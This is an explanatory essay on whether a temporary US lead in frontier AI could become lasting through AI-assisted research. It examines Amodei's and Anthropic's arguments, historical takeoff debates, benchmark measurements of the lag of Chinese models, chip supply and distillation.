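# Could a temporary lead in frontier AI become a lasting one through AI-assisted AI research?

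## What is the argument that a temporary lead could become lasting?

Companies in the United States and China are competing to build frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. American companies are ahead, probably by some months. The US government tries to keep them there with export controls, which limit the sale abroad of advanced chips and the machines that make them. In most technologies, a head start of a few months would matter little in the long run because competitors copy what works. Some people in the AI industry think AI is an exception. They argue that AI systems can do part of the research that leads to better ones, so whoever is ahead when this begins in earnest might pull further ahead and stay there.

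Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, made a widely quoted version of the argument in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that export controls on chips mattered more than before. He was responding to reasonable doubts about whether the controls were still useful, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled American ones on some tasks. DeepSeek had put the cost of training R1's underlying model at about $6 million.

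Amodei's argument starts from a forecast that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that making it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. (His fuller definition of such "powerful AI", repeated in *The Adolescence of Technology*, is a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, with all the tools of a person who works at a computer.) He expected several American companies to have the chips by then. China might or might not have them, and he described what could follow in each case.

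Amodei argued that if China gets millions of chips, the world will be bipolar, with both the US and China having AI that brings extremely rapid advances in science and technology. He did not expect that balance to last. He thought that even with equal AI, China could direct more talent, capital and focus to military uses and, with its large industrial base, might take a commanding lead in everything. If China cannot get the chips, the world will be unipolar, "at least temporarily", with only the US and its allies having such models.

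He said it was unclear how long the unipolar world would last, but saw "at least the possibility" that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage", because AI systems can eventually help make smarter AI systems. He hedged this claim heavily, but he wrote without hedging that well-enforced export controls are the only thing that can keep millions of chips from China.

### Chips, training and research

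A present-day AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, a computer gradually adjusts these numbers until the model does well at some task. The model first learns to predict the next piece of a text. A later stage, reinforcement learning, rewards it for solving problems whose answers a program can check. Each adjustment is simple arithmetic, but there are so many that companies spread the work over thousands of specialised chips. Companies need this computing power, or compute, to train models, to run the finished models for users (inference) and to test research ideas. People who quote the price of a single training run tend to leave out the compute used for research. RAND, an American policy institute, argues in *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) that companies with more advanced chips can run far more experiments than their competitors.

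Models improve fairly predictably with more compute, and researchers call these patterns scaling laws. In Amodei's made-up example, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. Software progress, meaning better algorithms, data and training methods, reduces the compute needed to reach any given level of performance, so an idea that doubles efficiency would let a company reach 40% for $5 million. Amodei guessed that software progress multiplies efficiency by roughly four each year. At that rate, a follower with a quarter of the leader's compute could match the leader's current model in a year, provided it had learned the same methods.

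So a shortage of chips alone only causes a delay. Amodei still thinks chips are decisive because, as the price of any given ability falls, companies do not keep the savings. They spend as much as before or more to get a smarter model, and the price of staying at the frontier rises.

Until recently, people did nearly all the work of finding these improvements. In AI-assisted AI research, AI systems do part or all of it, including writing the code, running the experiments and perhaps proposing the ideas. Recursive self-improvement occurs when each generation of AI systems builds a better successor with little or no human work. An intelligence explosion is a period in which this process makes AI progress accelerate, and a software intelligence explosion is one that needs no additional chips. Amodei assumes less than any of this, since he refers only to AI systems that "help". He does not say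 how much they must help before a lead begins to grow, and much of the dispute is about that question.

### Five premises

The argument is so short that it looks like one claim. It has at least five parts, and any of them can be false while the others are true:

1. Frontier models need very large stocks of chips.
2. China cannot get such stocks, whether by purchase, smuggling, rental abroad or its own manufacture.
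3. AI-assisted research makes the leader's progress compound, so that being ahead makes the leader faster.
4. The compounding outruns imitation. Imitation here covers theft, the study of published work and of open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download), and distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.
5. The lead lasts long enough for the leader to turn it into lasting power.

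The two premises about chips establish only that the US and its allies have a lead, not that it will last. In February 2025 Amodei told *ChinaTalk*, a newsletter and podcast, that China will probably catch up in chipmaking over 10 to 15 years. He considered this almost irrelevant because he expected the critical period to fall between 2026 and 2030. His answer works only if something preserves the lead after the chip shortage ends, and according to the argument, compounding research would do so.

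Without AI-assisted AI research, AI looks like earlier technologies. The blogger Scott Alexander gives the example of electricity in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. He writes that Thomas Edison may have won the race for electricity and got rich, but the balance of power between countries didn't change, and every developed country now has electricity.

However strongly AI research compounds, a lead may not last if followers can steal the resulting models and run them on a competitive scale. In *Dario Amodei On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, one objection was that China and several other countries could by default steal the first such models almost immediately. The reply was that even then they would probably lack the compute to run them on a competitive scale. If the reply is right, scarce chips would protect the leader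 even after a theft, by limiting how much followers could use the stolen models.

The argument also depends on all five conditions holding. Someone who gives each condition an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together about a one-in-three chance. The list doesn't cover whether a lasting American lead would be good. Mateusz's *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, which similarly divides the case for racing into parts, treats that as a separate thesis, as it does the claim that racing remains the best bet once rivals react to it.

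### What it means to be ahead

Writers on this subject use "lead" for three different things, including the lag and the capability gap. The lag is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. The capability gap is how much better the leader's system is at a given moment. Suppose the leader's best system can do coding tasks that take a skilled person four hours, the follower's can do one-hour tasks, and both sides double that length every four months. The follower is two doublings behind, so the lag is eight months and the capability gap is three hours. A year later, after three doublings, the leader is at 32 hours and the follower at eight. The gap has grown to 24 hours but the lag is still eight months, so whether the lead has grown depends on the measure.

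How much power a lead gives depends on which tasks only the leader's AI can do. Suppose that finding serious flaws in an adversary's military networks is a ten-hour task. The leader then has a weapon that the follower lacks for eight months, and the outcome depends on what the leader does in that time and how well the follower's other strengths compensate. If the task takes only five hours, both sides can do it by the end of that year, and the 24-hour gap may have very little military value.

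Amodei's statements are consistent only if a lead in time is distinguished from a lead in power. In the *ChinaTalk* interview, about a week after the essay, he said that he could imagine a gap of a couple of years at most, and that a longer one was not feasible. Yet the essay raises the possibility of a "commanding and long-lasting lead on the global stage". The charitable reading is that the lag stays short but the advantage in power outlasts it. He told ChinaTalk that with a two-year lead, the US might spend six months making its own systems safe, and could negotiate international rules for AI from a position of strength. He doubted that a plan to crush adversaries would work.

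This reading depends mostly on a lead being converted into power, which the essay barely discusses. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, among others, thinks that countries draw power more from spreading a technology through their economies than from having it first. The bipolar world raises another problem. If China's industry and military focus could turn merely equal AI into a commanding lead, then power depends on much besides models, and those same strengths would help China hold out against an American lead in models.

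### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Mateusz quotes the book's definition, which is superiority great enough to achieve "complete world domination". The term was associated with a scenario in which a single project's AI improves itself so fast that no one else can compete by the time it has finished. In that scenario, the size of the initial lead hardly matters.

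Whether a lead lasts depends a great deal on how gradual progress is. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought a slow takeoff was more likely than a fast one to end with several powers coexisting, partly because it could give competitors time to catch up.

Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a lead could be decisive even if AI takes off gradually. He granted the AI researcher Paul Christiano's picture of a gradual takeoff, which resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo argued that in the industrial era, a country 30 years ahead of all others could have conquered them. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a lead of between about four months and three years would be enough, which is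 an ordinary margin between technology projects.

The leader could extend its lead without producing more new ideas than the rest of the world combined. If every project can use its own secret ideas plus everything anyone has published, the project with the most secrets moves fastest and adds to its secrets fastest. Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30% chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, even in a gradual takeoff.

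Within months he found a mistake in this argument. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. Similarly, the lead in time stays constant only if each project relies on its own discoveries. When most discoveries are public, they speed up both projects, and the lead in time shrinks. In the coding example, suppose shared progress cuts the doubling time on both sides from four months to two. The leader's tasks are still four times as long, but the follower now needs four months to reach the leader's present level instead of eight.

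Faster progress by itself shortens the lag, unless the leader produces a large share of that progress and keeps it private. Kokotajlo no longer thought his general argument worked, but he still thought that a company responsible for about 30% of the strategically relevant research might make its lead last.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, brought the idea into the debate about China with his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). Its chapter "The Free World Must Prevail" relies on an analogy with the 1991 Gulf War. The US-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's very large army in technology and beat it in a 100-hour ground war, with 292 coalition deaths compared with tens of thousands of Iraqi deaths. He argued that superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans, could compress decades of military research into a few years, so a lead of one to three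 years might give as great an advantage as the coalition had. In a rapid intelligence explosion, he added, a lead of only months could be decisive, because that might be all the time between roughly human-level systems and far superhuman ones.

The analogy covers only the last step of the argument, which is what an army can do with a generation of better weapons once it has built them and trained with them. It does not show whether a lead in research would produce such weapons before the follower catches up.

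Aschenbrenner and Amodei also disagree about what would keep China behind. Aschenbrenner thought that China could make good enough AI chips with its existing manufacturing process, that electric power would limit the largest projects before chips did, and that China builds power stations much faster than the US. He worried that unless American laboratories improved their security, China would steal their algorithms, which might give them an advantage equivalent to ten or even a hundred times more compute. He is therefore less confident than Amodei that chips would secure a lead, though he is more confident that a lead would be decisive.

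Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this idea the dominance doctrine and state it in its strongest form: once AI systems do most AI research, any gap can only grow, and even a small lead becomes insurmountable. They cite Amodei's "parlayed" sentence in support, though it is much weaker. They also quote his earlier essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), where he wrote that democracies "may be able to parlay their AI superiority into a durable advantage". In that passage he attributes the advantage to the democracies' economic and military strength, and does not claim that AI systems will help to build AI systems.

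### Anthropic's restatement of May 2026

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) describes two scenarios for that year, by which time the company expects transformative AI to exist. In the scenario it hopes for, Washington tightens export controls, disrupts distillation by Chinese laboratories and speeds up the adoption of AI. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the lead is growing. In the other scenario, Washington leaves the loopholes open. Chinese models trail by only a few months, and China compensates by deploying them faster at home and selling them cheaply abroad.

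The mechanism is the same as in 2025, with the missing step added. Anthropic argues that more compute allows more experiments, which lead to the discovery of better algorithms. This feedback loop tightens as frontier models do more of the research. Anthropic writes that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage, and from there into a durable lead".

Anthropic states as fact the compounding that Amodei's January 2025 essay called possible, though it supports the claim with reasoning about experiments, not a measurement of how much the loop adds to the American lead. The promised result is now smaller. In Amodei's unipolar world, China did not have the strongest models, at least for a time. In Anthropic's better scenario, China gets equivalent models a year or two late, which is about the longest lead Amodei had thought possible in his interview. Anthropic says even this only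 "may be possible", and only if policymakers act soon.

Anthropic also concedes that neither side will reach a point where it has won for good. It describes an ongoing contest on four fronts: the capability of models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and political stability through the economic upheaval. It considers capability the most important, but says a country with slightly weaker models could still come out ahead by using them better. An analysis in *Lawfare*, a publication on national security law, makes the same concession but argues that a temporary lead brings only minimal rewards, because weapons technology has always spread quickly to countries able to build it and AI will spread even faster. The analysis allows an exception for a leader that uses its temporary lead to disable its rival permanently.

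Amodei's own writing is not precise about how long a lag would have to be to matter in war. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, another 2026 essay, he compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. Three years is longer than both the lead Anthropic hopes for and the gap he had called feasible. He also writes there that powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws hold for another year or two, which is slightly later than his earlier date of 2026 or 2027.

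Anthropic has a financial interest here because it sells access to its own frontier models, and the measures it recommends would hold back its Chinese competitors. It has also used a similar idea to raise capital. Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch deck in which Anthropic claimed that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the largest technology companies also promoting the race with China, in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings.

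However, Anthropic's account of the present raises a difficulty for its thesis. It says that the US and its allies already have far more compute than China, and that American models are at least several months ahead. It attributes the Chinese laboratories' closeness to their talent, smuggled chips, rented foreign data centres, and distillation of American models. If that is right, access to American chips and imitation of American models have so far offset much of whatever compounding there has been, and a lasting lead depends on stopping both.

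## Would a shortage of chips leave only the US and its allies with frontier models?

American companies are already alone at the frontier, but Chinese models usually reach the same level within months. The research institute Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model that has led the index since 2023 came from the United States. Through December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with lags ranging from four to 14 months.

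At any given time, only the US and its allies have the most capable models, as in Amodei's unipolar world, but China soon reaches each level of ability too. This short lag casts some doubt on the two premises about chips, that frontier models need very large stocks of them and that China cannot get them. The US has several times as much compute as China, so if both premises were true, one might expect a longer lag, or one that grows. Either the models need fewer chips than assumed, or Chinese laboratories can use more chips than the national totals suggest, or a large shortage produces only a short lag.

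### How far behind Chinese models are

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated the lag of open-weight models. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and published the results in May. In July, it published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model from another Chinese company. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested both models on hacking tasks for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, also published in July. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, adds an October estimate for hacking.

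| Measured by | Models | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models, January to May | 4 months (6 on a stricter test) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | about 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | about 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | about 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
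| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The figures differ partly because the lag has no single definition. Measuring it means finding the American model that a Chinese model matches and counting the months between their releases, but two models almost never score exactly the same. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 describes comparing the Chinese model with the nearest frontier model above it, comparing it with the nearest one below, or fitting smooth lines to both countries' progress and measuring the distance between them.

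The estimated lag of a Chinese model depends considerably on which US model it is compared with. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scores 151.6 in Epoch AI's table. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores 153.5. Kimi K2.6 is therefore eight months behind measured from GPT-5, but five months behind measured from Gemini 3 Pro.

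Epoch AI got its four-month figure by taking the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and finding the latest date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. Since the scores are uncertain, it recalculated the index many times from randomly resampled results and counted the open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This is a generous test, and the lag rises to six months if the open-weight model's estimated score has to be strictly higher. The lag can also be estimated from the average difference in score, which was eight points. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so eight points represent about seven months of progress.

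Open-weight models are an imperfect proxy for Chinese models, because some American companies publish weights and some Chinese companies keep theirs private. In spring 2026 this made little difference, since the open-weight Kimi K2.6 outscored closed models such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus. But in May Anthropic observed that Chinese laboratories seemed to be moving towards keeping their best models to themselves. If they do, comparisons based on open-weight models will overstate how far behind China is.

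The choice of tests can matter even more than the definition. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's benchmarks it was about as capable as GPT-5, released eight months earlier. CAISI used a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

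p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, weighting five fields equally. On its published scale, each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, scored 1,260. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the time a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. An eight-month lag can therefore mean a large gap in capability.

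Much of the disagreement between DeepSeek and CAISI comes from saturated benchmarks, on which all good models score near the maximum. On three mathematics contests, V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 between 96% and 100%, which is almost no evidence about which is better. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite small programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%. CAISI is a US government body, but it committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked those on which the Chinese model did badly.

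*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, also found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models, by almost a factor of two. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or not, and Epoch AI suspects that the makers of open-weight models do more of this. Private tests can instead overstate the gap, because the people running them often access Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and poor hosting can make the models look worse than they are. CAISI avoided this problem by running V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers.

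The hacking results are the most useful for an argument about national power. UK AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as the best American models of February. UK AISI also ran longer exercises on simulated company networks, including a 32-step attack that it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model from November 2025. UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so by its tests the lag had shortened. Epoch AI's October figure of six to seven months comes from a different index, so it does not establish whether the lag then grew again.

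UK AISI warns that matching the models of February 2026 does not indicate how soon anyone will match those of April. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability that the institute had seen since it began testing in 2023.

### The case of Kimi K3

After Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, many commentators concluded that China's lag had almost vanished. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said that America's commanding lead was gone. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that China was six to eight months behind. It also reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis placed K3 behind only the two newest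 American models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

K3's most striking results were preference scores. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that K3 took first place for building website front ends on Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. K3 tied with GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's general text ranking. These votes show what users like, which matters for sales, but voters are less able to judge work they could not do themselves, and few ask for anything near the limit of what a frontier model can do.

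A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported tests of that harder kind. In the simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and the two most reliable American models completed it six and seven times. The institutes also tested the models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google Chrome. The best American models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of their own choosing, with about 20 of the flaws, and K3 did so with none.

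These tests covered only one field, and the institutes called them preliminary. The institutes also tested the American models without the safeguards ordinary users encounter, which is right for measuring what a government or laboratory could do but not for comparing products. Still, K3 scored 32% on the browser flaws, while GPT-5.5, a model nearly three months older, had scored about 41% in CAISI's slightly earlier run of the same benchmark, so the lag for this kind of work was longer than the "weeks" in the headlines.

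Public tests don't include models that laboratories have not released. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and Epoch AI notes that the leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models, so its estimate of the lag may be too short. The 2026 evidence suggests a lag of four to eight months in general ability. The lag is shorter for conversation and web design, and could be longer for the hardest tasks, on which the American models of spring 2026 had widened their lead.

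### How many chips a frontier model takes

Amodei's first premise is about models that will need millions of chips. The models released so far have needed far fewer, at least for their final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, which came out in January 2026. It estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 11 times as many, but labels that estimate speculative.

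If a chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, which is about right for Nvidia's H100, it does about 3 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. Training each model in that time would have taken roughly 2,000 chips for Kimi K2.5 and roughly 21,000 for GPT-5, so a country does not need millions of chips for runs of that size. A larger run also does not guarantee a better model. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of the training compute for xAI's Grok 4, an American model from July 2025, is about 86 times the figure for Kimi K2.5, yet Grok 4 scores slightly lower on the index.

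A laboratory needs chips for more than the final training run. DeepSeek's $6 million was the cost of one run, and AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* cites a later analysis that put the real cost closer to $1.6 billion, presumably because it counted the equipment that DeepSeek owned. The premise may also become true as models grow. For the models that existed by early 2026, however, only a weaker version holds, which is that a laboratory needs many chips to work out how to build a frontier model but fewer to build one once it knows how.

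### Where China gets its chips

China makes few of the chips it needs. Chipmakers use light to print circuits onto silicon wafers, and the most advanced circuits require extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines for this, and China cannot buy them. Chinese chipmakers use older deep ultraviolet machines, and Anthropic wants the US government to restrict the sale and servicing of those too. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle, and China cannot yet make this memory in large quantities.

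Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps which forecasts that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that Huawei will produce less, since the percentage would also halve if Huawei's output stayed the same and Nvidia's doubled. The comparison leaves out other Chinese designers and the chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves, so it could overstate or understate the US lead over China.

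Chip counts also hide differences in how much silicon and memory the chips need. According to AI Futures Project, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, built to rival Nvidia's best system, needs about twice the silicon area and twice the memory area to match its performance. Huawei's system used wafers from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from Samsung in South Korea. The gap would probably be larger with Chinese wafers and memory.

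China has many more AI chips than you would expect from Huawei's output. AI Futures Project estimates that in 2024 the US had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15% and everyone else 10%, and it expected these shares to stay about the same through 2027. It also says that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and paid around 60% more for the same computing power than they would have without the controls. On those figures, Chinese companies would have added a little under a sixth as much computing power as American ones. If China holds 15% of the world's chips and Huawei makes only a few per cent as much as Nvidia, most of China's computing power must depend on foreign factories.

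Some of it came through legal purchases, such as the large numbers of chips DeepSeek bought shortly before the controls took effect. Smuggling is another route. Anthropic cites a case in which US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The allegations are unproven, but they give a sense of scale. At an assumed $50,000 for each chip and its share of the server, $2.5 billion would pay for 50,000 chips. That is about 25 times what the final run of Kimi K2.5 needed by the calculation above, and a twentieth of a million.

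A laboratory can also use chips without importing them. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, train their flagship models on restricted American chips in data centres in Southeast Asia. US export law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use, so this route requires no smuggling. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close this route, but the Senate had not passed the bill when Anthropic described it in May.

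Washington can also license sales of restricted chips. In the worse of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, China meets its domestic needs with licensed, smuggled and remotely used American chips, which frees it to export its own older chips. Even perfect enforcement would not stop sales that the government has approved, which qualifies Amodei's claim that well-enforced controls are the only thing keeping millions of chips from China.

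Anthropic's most quoted figure, that the US will have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, assumes that Washington tightens its restrictions, as the company wants. Lack of money also constrains China's AI sector. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, which would not buy a large modern data centre at any price the controls might allow. Some of the gap in chips would therefore remain even if the controls disappeared.

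### Why national totals mislead

Individual companies or state projects train models, and each can use only the chips it has gathered in one place or linked together. AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, bases its argument on this limit. It estimates that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, not all of it used for AI, while OpenAI had 5% to 10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. In its scenario, China starts gathering most of its chips into one national project in 2026. That project ends up with 10% of the world's compute, compared with 15% to 20% for the leading American project. The US as a whole has five times as much compute as China in the scenario, but its leading project has only 1.5 to two times as much as China's, and China stays three to six months behind through 2028.

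The compute a laboratory has for developing its next model also depends on how much it uses to serve customers. Suppose an American laboratory has ten units of compute and uses seven for customers, while a Chinese one has two and uses one. The American laboratory has five times as much compute overall but only three times as much for development. The development gap would instead be larger than the overall gap if the Chinese laboratory used a larger share of its compute for customers than the American one did. Paying customers also finance more chips, so a laboratory that uses much of its compute to serve them may not stay at a disadvantage for long.

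A short calculation shows how a shortage of chips translates into months. Assume that a model's ability depends on the compute behind it multiplied by the efficiency of the software, and that both sides use the same software. If the leader has k times the follower's compute, the follower reaches the leader's present level when its own compute times efficiency has grown k-fold. If that product grows by a factor of g each year, the lag is

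lag in months = 12 × log k / log g.

The table uses Amodei's guess of a fourfold yearly gain in software efficiency, first with the follower's stock of chips fixed (g = 4) and then with the stock doubling every year (g = 8).

| Leader's compute as a multiple of the follower's | Lag with a fixed stock of chips | Lag with a stock that doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.5 months | 2.3 months |
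| 2 | 6 months | 4 months |
| 5 | 14 months | 9 months |
| 11 | 21 months | 14 months |

Because the lag depends on the logarithm of the leader's advantage, each doubling of that advantage adds the same four to six months. Even an enormous advantage in chips therefore produces a lag of only a year or two when software improves quickly and both sides have it, which resolves much of the puzzle. The calculation also fits both sides' forecasts, although neither side presents its forecast this way. AI Futures Project's ratio of 1.5 to two yields a lag close to its forecast of three to six months, and the "11 times" estimate yields one within the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for. The two disagree mainly about how large the advantage will be in the computing power that determines the lag.

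The formula still predicts a longer lag than the one measured. By AI Futures Project's shares, OpenAI has five to ten times DeepSeek's compute, which implies a lag of nine to 20 months, but CAISI measured eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek may have had more chips by 2026, or Amodei's guess may be too low. If compute and software together multiplied a follower's capacity by 16 each year, the predicted lag would be seven to ten months, which roughly matches CAISI's measurement. The formula also assumes that software progress reaches every laboratory equally, although chips help laboratories make that progress.

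AI Futures Project doubts that China's researchers could make up for its shortage of chips. It points out that methods leak quickly between companies in both directions, that the US draws on talent from all over the world, and that researchers need compute to test their ideas. In its model of a future with near-superintelligent AI, a workforce 1,000 times larger makes progress only 25 times faster. It concludes that a Chinese advantage of two to four times in talent would make little difference. That conclusion seems hasty, because when returns diminish, the first additions help most. If returns diminished at an even rate as the workforce grew to 1,000 times its size, four times the researchers would make progress almost twice as fast. The leaks are the stronger reason for doubt, because they would carry the extra Chinese discoveries to American laboratories as well.

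The forecast of a three-to-six-month lag has held up reasonably well, though most 2026 measurements found a slightly longer one. The reasoning behind it has not been tested much, because the Chinese models closest to the frontier in 2026 came from separate companies, not a single national project. Those companies were DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, which had roughly 300 employees. If the lag is already this short while China's chips are spread across companies, pooling them could shorten it further.

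AI Futures Project's confidence depends on timing, since it expected the decisive period to come in 2027 and 2028, when Chinese factories would still be behind. If the US keeps enforcing its controls as loosely as it has, the group thinks China may make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s. Strict enforcement, extended to chipmaking equipment and components, could delay that until the late 2030s. The group accepts that if an intelligence explosion came only in the 2030s, China would be in a strong position, with plentiful electricity as well as chips. So the second premise, that China cannot get enough chips, is true only for a limited time, which depends partly on enforcement. The group notes that the American agency responsible for the controls had a budget of only $200 million, and that a Washington think tank had estimated that better enforcement would cost $57 million.

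### Why the lag is so short

Analysts quoted in Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China's burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) took K3's release as a sign of the limits of American chip controls. A week earlier, the research company SemiAnalysis had written that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. K3 did not quite refute this, since by early assessments it still fell short of Fable 5. But it came close enough to Fable 5 that its performance needs explaining, and the proposed explanations lead to different expectations about the effect of tighter controls.

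Anthropic attributes the short lag to leaks in the controls. If Anthropic is right, K3 shows the limits of enforcement but is little evidence on whether scarce chips matter. Anthropic cites reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips, and statements by Chinese executives that lack of compute is holding them back. One executive called the effect of receiving restricted American chips "huge, really huge". Executives who want more chips have a reason to say this, but they would be unlikely to ask for them if they had found a good substitute. If leaks do explain the short lag, tighter controls should lengthen it, but slowly, because chips already in China would keep working for years. By the formula above, halving the compute of Chinese laboratories relative to American ones would add four to six months.

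More efficient methods are a second possible cause. In written testimony to a congressional committee on China in April 2026, Kyle Chan described Chinese laboratories' push to use quantization, which stores a model's numbers with less precision so that it runs on fewer chips. Moonshot built one of its models to work with four-bit numbers, which can take only 16 different values. American laboratories also use quantization, but Chan says it is far more central to Chinese research, largely from necessity. Prices in UK AISI's tests fit his account. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But these are list prices, which a company can set below cost or well above it.

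If efficiency is the main reason, Chinese laboratories will keep their methods whatever the US government does, and tighter controls would give them more reason to look for new ones. That would not necessarily shrink the lag, because when Chinese companies publish a method, American companies can use it too, and on more chips. A published method closes the gap only while Chinese companies are using it and American companies are not.

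Shared software progress does not seem to be enough to explain Kimi K2.5's performance. Epoch AI estimates that it scored less than two points below GPT-5 after a final training run with about an eleventh of the compute. It came out less than six months after GPT-5. At Amodei's rate, software progress over that time would have reduced the compute needed by about half, which leaves a factor of nearly six unexplained. Some of that may come from errors in the estimates, or from public benchmarks that overstate Kimi's ability. Moonshot may also have had better methods or learned directly from American models.

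Copying, mainly through distillation, would explain that last possibility. McGuire, a speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, argues that distillation lets companies skip a large part of an expensive training process. He notes that K3 often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude. This is some evidence of distillation, but a model could also pick up the habit from Claude's text that others had posted online.

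If Chinese laboratories stay close mainly by copying, tighter limits on chips would change little at first. The laboratories could train on the answers of each new American model, and their lag would depend on how long the copying took. Anthropic concedes only that a laboratory needs some minimum of compute to distil effectively, so a severe enough shortage would eventually hinder copying. Laboratories also cannot easily copy a model that outsiders are unable to query. K3 may have done poorly on the browser flaws because American companies restrict their models' help with hacking, which leaves less to copy, but a shortage of compute would explain the results equally well.

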